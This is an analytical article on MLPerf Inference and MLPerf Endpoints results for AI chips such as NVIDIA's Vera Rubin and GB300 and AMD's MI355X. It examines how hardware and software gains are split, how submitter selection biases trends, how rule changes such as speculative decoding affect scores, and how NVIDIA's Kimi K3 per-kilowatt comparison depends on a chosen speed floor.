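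NVIDIA's headline claim for Vera Rubin in v6.1 was "up to 3.7x" the throughput of the GB300. vLLM ties this figure to a vision-language model, and only the ratio for Qwen3-VL 235B in the interactive scenario fits. In that test, the model labels products in a shop's catalogue from their pictures and text. The limit on delay is 1.5 seconds in the interactive scenario, compared with 12 seconds in the server scenario. Under the 1.5-second limit, Vera Rubin kept 55% of its offline throughput and the GB300 kept 27%. The 3.7x figure is therefore the product of Vera Rubin's 1.83x offline advantage and a 2.04x gain from keeping a larger share of its offline throughput under that limit.

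HardverFokusz instead reported that Vera Rubin was 95% faster than the GB300, without naming a test. The closest match is the 92% advantage on Qwen3-VL in the server scenario. A buyer who runs large batches can expect a speedup closer to 1.92 times than to 3.7 times.

Vera Rubin's measured advantage also depends on which GB300 result it is compared with. In the DeepSeek-R1 server scenario, the advantage is a factor of 2.32 over NVIDIA's four-rack GB300 system but only 2.03 over Nebius's single GB300 rack from v6.0. All the Vera Rubin results are previews on a chip whose software is still at an early stage, so later rounds may well raise them.

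### Why the split is not unique

DeepSeek-R1 offline is a good test of whether the total gain can be written as a hardware factor multiplied by a software factor, because the GB200 and the GB300 both have results in v5.1 and v6.1. The figures are again in tokens per second per chip.

| Chip | v5.1 | v6.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 4,024 | 7,261 |
| GB300 | 5,842 | 9,393 |

Moving from the GB200 with v5.1 software to the GB300 with v6.1 software multiplies throughput by 2.33. The split between hardware and software gains depends on which change is counted first, and both orders are valid. If the chip changes first, hardware contributes a factor of 1.45 and software 1.61. If the software changes first, hardware contributes 1.29 and software 1.80.

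The two disagree because the improvements overlap. Each one alone, starting from the GB200 in v5.1, gives 1.45 for the chip and 1.80 for the software, and multiplying these predicts a total gain of 2.62. The correct equation has a third factor for the interaction:

total gain = hardware × software × interaction

2.33 = 1.45 × 1.80 × 0.89

The geometric mean of the two orders gives a single estimate for each factor, 1.37 for hardware and 1.70 for software. This treats the chip and the software symmetrically, but it is a convention. Both factors are also approximate. The v5.1 systems had 72 chips and the v6.1 systems had 288, so the "software" factor includes any loss from joining racks. In addition, Microsoft's Azure, not NVIDIA, entered the GB200 system in v6.1.

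Often one of the four cells is missing. In v5.1, NVIDIA compared the GB200 with the H200, a chip from the previous generation, using its own unverified H200 result of 1,253 tokens per second per chip. The GB200 was 3.2 times as fast. But the GB200 ran DeepSeek-R1 in NVFP4, and the H200 has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, so the new software could not have had the same effect on the old chip. NVIDIA could have run the 8-bit version on the GB200 to show what the new chip adds with the old format, but it published no such result. Without that result, even the two-order method cannot divide the 3.2-fold gain between hardware and software. The 4-bit circuits are useless without a conversion method that keeps the model above the accuracy minimum, and the conversion brings much less speed on a chip that lacks them.

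The missing run would be easier to do on Vera Rubin. vLLM says the kernels it wrote for the GB200's generation also work on the new chip, and that it has since added versions tuned for Vera Rubin. One change splits the expert weights so that each part of the chip reads only from the memory nearest to it. Running the old and tuned kernels on the same Vera Rubin rack would measure how much of the new chip's advantage depends on software written for it.

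## Who submits, and which tests change

Entering MLPerf Inference is voluntary, so missing results affect trends as well as single comparisons. MLCommons accepts submissions only from its members and test partners, who choose their own tests, scenarios and system sizes. They also run the tests on their own machines, so a company knows its score before it decides whether to submit it. This pushes trends upwards. If new software makes a chip faster on five tests and slower on a sixth, the company can skip the sixth, and the public record then contains five matched pairs that all show gains. Preview systems are an exception, because their submitters must submit again later and match the earlier performance.

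### Who is missing

The first round had 14 submitters. insideHPC gives 27 for v5.1, a record at the time. The number fell to 24 in v6.0 and rose to 30 in v6.1. (MLCommons's co-founder, Kanter (2026), in *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0*, called 24 a record too, which the v5.1 figure contradicts.)

These counts overstate the variety of hardware. taekim's newsletter post *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* lists accelerators from only three makers (NVIDIA, AMD and Intel) in v6.0. Most of the other submitters build or rent out systems that contain those chips. The Decoder counts 14 partners on NVIDIA's platform and nine on AMD's. Adding the three chipmakers gives 26 names, but only 24 organisations submitted, so at least two partners entered systems of both kinds.

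Google entered its Trillium TPU, an AI chip of its own design, in v5.0. It entered no TPU in v5.1 or v6.0, although by v6.0 it had a newer one, Ironwood. Cerebras, which specialises in inference chips, was also absent from v6.0. A missing system affects the best-result trend only if it would have come first. If Ironwood would have won a test in v6.0, the best result for that round is too low, and so is the gain since v5.0. If Google then entered a winning TPU in a later round, that round's gain would be too high, because it would include progress Google made during the rounds without a TPU entry. A missing system probably has little effect on the median, lowering it if the system would have scored in the upper half and raising it otherwise.

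AMD skipped DeepSeek-R1 in v6.0, told taekim that it intended to submit results in future, and entered the test in v6.1. A 512-chip cluster of AMD's MI355X took the lead in that round, so some of the rise in the record between the two rounds may be speed that AMD's chips already had in April. AMD's own entries may have lowered the median. Mathews describes AMD's own multi-server entry as a GPT-OSS 120B system, so its DeepSeek-R1 entries were presumably eight-chip servers, and small systems lower the median where racks are common.

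Only NVIDIA entered every new model and scenario in v6.0. When only one chipmaker enters a test, the trend in best results mostly follows that company's release schedule. Rivals that join later can raise the best result but cannot lower it, so new entrants bias this trend upwards. The median can fall when slower systems join, even if every earlier entrant has improved.

Submitters' choice of system size can also make a chip look better. In v5.1, Wccftech credited AMD's MI355X with a 27% lead over NVIDIA's GB200 on Llama 3.1 405B offline. The comparison was with the GB200 because nobody had entered an eight-chip GB300 system for that test. On DeepSeek-R1 in the same round, an eight-chip GB300 system was 44% faster than the GB200 equivalent, so a GB300 entry might well have erased AMD's lead. AMD had also pruned and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 405B for the round, which only the open division allows,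 so the chips may not have run the same model.

The choice of division can change the round in which a gain appears. AMD reported that the MI355X was 2.7 times as fast as its predecessor, the MI325X, on Llama 2 70B in v5.1's server scenario, but it entered the new chip in the open division. For v6.0 it reported 3.1 times. An analyst who uses only closed results therefore records the whole 3.1-fold gain in v6.0, while one who includes open results records a 2.7-fold gain in v5.1 and a further gain of about 15% in v6.0, provided AMD used roughly the same MI325X baseline both times.

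The individual numbers can still be accurate. Competitors review every entry, and in v6.0 the nine partners on AMD hardware scored within 4% of AMD's own results. AMD also publishes its software packages, compressed model weights and instructions for repeating the runs. This is good evidence that an entry is repeatable but weaker evidence that it is typical, since partners can use the same chips and tuned software. Reviewers also cannot check a result that a company never submitted.

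### How the tests change

Five of the eleven data centre tests in v6.0 were new or updated. Four were new models, and the fifth was the interactive scenario for DeepSeek-R1. Frank Han of Dell, a co-chair of the working group, called v6.0 the most significant revision of the suite to date.

| Test | Task | First round | Status at v6.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Image classification | v0.5 | No longer on NVIDIA's list |
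| BERT | Answering questions about a text | v0.7 | No longer on NVIDIA's list |
| GPT-J | Summarising news | v3.1 | Replaced by Llama 3.1 8B in v5.1 |
| DLRM-DCNv2 | Recommendation | v3.1 | Replaced by DLRMv3 in v6.0 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Image generation | v4.0 | No longer on NVIDIA's list |
| Llama 2 70B | Answering questions | v4.0 | In use |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Questions, maths and code | v4.1 | In use |
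| Llama 3.1 405B | Long documents | v5.0 | In use |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | v5.1 | In use |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Summarising news | v5.1 | In use |
| Whisper | Speech to text | v5.1 | In use |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Reasoning and summaries | v6.0 | In use |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | Pictures and text | v6.0 | In use |
| Wan 2.2 | Video generation | v6.0 | In use |
| DLRMv3 | Recommendation | v6.0 | In use |
| End-to-end RAG | Answering from a document collection | v6.1 | New |
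| Edge Agentic Inference | Coding agent on a small machine | v6.1 | New |

Llama 2 70B is the oldest language model on NVIDIA's list of models in use at v6.1. ResNet-50 has the longest series of results in the benchmark, covering at least eleven rounds, but the test was removed before chips such as Vera Rubin arrived, so the series cannot include them.

The switch from DLRM-DCNv2 to DLRMv3 left the same kind of gap as the switch from GPT-J to Llama 3.1 8B, so nobody can calculate how much recommendation improved between v5.1 and v6.0. DLRMv3 is built on the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, and runs on a different dataset, so a ratio between the two scores would mostly reflect the change of workload.

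The new series then starts from software that engineers have had little time to tune. For example, DeepSeek-R1's server throughput rose 2.77-fold in its second round, but in the second round of GPT-OSS 120B the best results on NVIDIA hardware rose by at most 14%. The GB300 first appeared in the same round as DeepSeek-R1 and was already in its second round when GPT-OSS 120B was introduced. A new chip may therefore contribute more to rapid early growth than a new test does, though two tests are too few to be sure.

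MLCommons accepts these breaks to keep the results relevant to buyers. According to AIwire (2025), it said it added Llama 3.1 405B because the industry was moving towards larger models and organisations trying to deploy them needed results at that scale. For v6.0, it cited a shift towards more specialised and capable open models. Keeping every old test would preserve the trend, but a company choosing chips for a chatbot in 2026 would learn little from a ResNet-50 score.

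### Changes to the rules

A rule change can raise results even when the chip and the model stay the same. The clearest recent example is speculative decoding, a guess-and-check method that includes multi-token prediction. MLCommons set its first standard for it in v6.0 and allowed it only in DeepSeek-R1's interactive scenario.

All submitters must use the official prediction head, the small add-on network that makes the guesses, with the same settings. It guesses three steps ahead and follows one candidate at each step. They may not retrain the head, store its weights in a shorter number format or artificially raise the share of guesses that the system accepts.

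A little arithmetic shows why MLCommons was so strict. Suppose each guess is right with probability *p*, provided the guesses before it were right. The average number of tokens from one pass is then

1 + *p* + *p*² + *p*³

With *p* = 0.7 this is 2.53, and with *p* = 0.9 it is 3.44, or 36% more. Without the ban, a submitter could have trained the head on questions like those in the test and raised throughput by perhaps a third without faster hardware. Customers who ask other questions would have seen little benefit.

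According to Digital Matters, MLCommons allowed speculative decoding in two interactive tests in v6.1. When a test first allows the technique, the gain over the previous round combines the effect of the new rule with any real improvement in the software. At *p* = 0.7, the rule change alone could multiply throughput by up to 2.5, before accounting for the work of making and checking the guesses. DeepSeek-R1's interactive series has no such jump, because that scenario allowed speculative decoding from the start. However, comparing its interactive and server results in v6.0 means comparing a test that allowed the technique with one that didn't.

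GPT-OSS 120B was the first test to measure speed and accuracy on different data. The speed test uses medical article summarisation at low reasoning effort, with inputs averaging 5,000 tokens and outputs averaging 1,250. The accuracy test uses competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science at high effort, with answers of up to 32,768 tokens. This would have let a submitter build a fast mode that handled summaries but failed at mathematics, so MLCommons added two audits. One checks accuracy on the science questions while the system runs in performance mode, and the other requires the average output length to stay within 10% of the reference. Unlike DeepSeek-R1's, the published throughput still measures speed on fairly easy work.

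Smaller shifts are harder to see because MLCommons's review committee deliberates in private. Its decisions don't set precedents, so until MLCommons writes one into the rules, committees in two rounds could judge the same technique differently, and an outsider might never learn why a score changed.

### The distance from real services

Submitters tune their systems for a known workload, while Digital Matters points out that most customers run stock settings unless someone tunes the system for them. This makes MLPerf results faster than ordinary use. Accuracy rules can have the opposite effect, because MLPerf rejects entries below a minimum accuracy, while a commercial service can give up accuracy for speed without telling anyone. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compared 103 hosted versions of six open-weight models with copies the firm ran itself. Of the 103, 24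 scored significantly lower on tool use, scientific reasoning and recall from long texts combined. Some providers had compressed the weights or capped the length of answers, and some had shipped bugs.

The workload has changed as well. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report in *AgentX* that long sessions with AI agents now dominate production traffic. An agent resends its growing history to the model at every turn, so a service can store and reuse most of its earlier computation. In the AgentX benchmark, more than 95% of what systems need is already stored. MLPerf Inference's language tests consist mostly of separate requests and give no credit for such reuse. The two tests added in v6.1 resemble current products more closely. The RAG test, for example, times a chain of models that finds passages in a document collection, ranks them and writes an answer.

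MLCommons's larger response is MLPerf Endpoints, which it first demonstrated in March 2026. In MLPerf Inference, the load generator and the model server run together on the submitter's machine. In Endpoints, a separate program sends requests to a web address, so the same test works on a company's own rack and on a rented cloud service (MLCommons, 2026). The submitter repeats the run with different numbers of simultaneous requests to produce a curve of total throughput against interactivity, the tokens per second that each user receives.

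MLCommons draws the curve in steps instead of interpolating between the measured points, because a smooth line could imply performance that no system had reached. But submitters may retune the system for each point, so the curve shows performance with the best configuration for each level of traffic. A service that keeps one configuration all day would fall below parts of the curve.

Endpoints also drops fixed rounds. Submitters can publish reviewed results at any time and add points as their software matures. In Inference v6.0, AMD advertised a faster result that it had obtained after the deadline and MLCommons had not verified. Under rolling submission, AMD could have sent that result for review. But gains are no longer measured over a standard interval, so anyone who quotes one has to give both dates.

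Participation remains voluntary, and the mix of companies may differ from round to round. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* page lists Google among the five submitters to the March demonstration, but the v6.0 results, published two weeks later, included no TPU.

A strong result in Endpoints can also fail to qualify for Inference. In July 2026, CoreWeave reached 441,740 tokens per second on DeepSeek-R1 with 68 GB200 chips, on a standard production cluster serving 16,384 requests at once. One request in twenty waited 5.77 seconds or longer for its first token. That is too slow for the server scenario in MLPerf Inference, where 99% of requests must receive their first token within 2 seconds.

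### The Kimi K3 comparison

The first full version, Endpoints v1.0, came out in November 2026 with coding and office tasks for agents. NVIDIA (2026) reports that the typical context in these sessions grows from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th. NVIDIA's headline comparison uses Kimi K3, a large open model built for agents. Koparkar summarised the result as a gain of more than 10 times per watt.

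| Kimi K3 | Vera Rubin | GB300 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 32 | 48 | 0.67 |
| Simultaneous requests | 1,024 | 48 | 21.3 |
| Tokens per second | 41,414 | 2,210 | 18.7 |
| Tokens per second for each user | 50.4 | 56.2 | 0.90 |
| Time to first token (90th percentile) | 4.7 s | 2.3 s | 2.0 |
| Power | 100.89 kW | 60 kW | 1.68 |
| **Tokens per second per kilowatt** | **410** | **36.8** | **11.1** |
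| **Tokens per second per chip** | **1,294** | **46.1** | **28.1** |

Vera Rubin's advantage over GB300 is 11 times per kilowatt and 28 times per chip. The per-chip figure is about 2.5 times higher because NVIDIA allots 3.15 kilowatts to each Vera Rubin chip and 1.25 to each GB300. The per-kilowatt figure is more relevant to an operator who is short of electricity. It is less reliable than a power result in MLPerf Inference, which comes from a meter at the wall, because NVIDIA uses provisioned power, the supply set aside for a system, and actual consumption may differ.

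Both ratios also depend heavily on the minimum speed NVIDIA chose, 50 tokens per second for each user. The GB300 system met it with only one request per chip, while Vera Rubin handled 32 per chip. Such a minimum can magnify a difference between chips. Suppose an old chip needs 16 milliseconds for each step plus 1 millisecond for every answer in the batch, and a new chip needs half as long for both.

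| Minimum tokens per second for each user | Old chip, total tokens per second | New chip, total tokens per second | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 840 | 1,840 | 2.2 |
| 25 | 600 | 1,600 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 200 | 1,200 | 6.0 |
| 62.5 | 0 | 1,000 | – |

The new chip is twice as fast in every respect, but its throughput is 6 times the old chip's at a floor of 50, and the ratio grows without limit as the floor approaches 62.5, where the old chip can no longer serve anyone. A provider of fast coding agents may need such a floor, in which case the large ratio is the relevant one. The ratio would probably be far smaller for overnight work with no one waiting.

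The stepped curve adds to the effect. The GB300 was measured at 56.2 tokens per second per user, comfortably above the floor. A run with slightly more requests might still have met the floor with higher throughput, which would have reduced Vera Rubin's lead. The floor also doesn't include the wait for the first token, which was twice as long on Vera Rubin.

NVIDIA reports gains of 5 to 10 times per kilowatt across the three models it tested, so Kimi K3 is the most favourable case. At the same number of simultaneous requests, each user's tokens arrived 3 to 5 times as fast. As of 16 November 2026, MLCommons had verified the GB300 result on Kimi K3, but the Vera Rubin result was provisional and could change in peer review.
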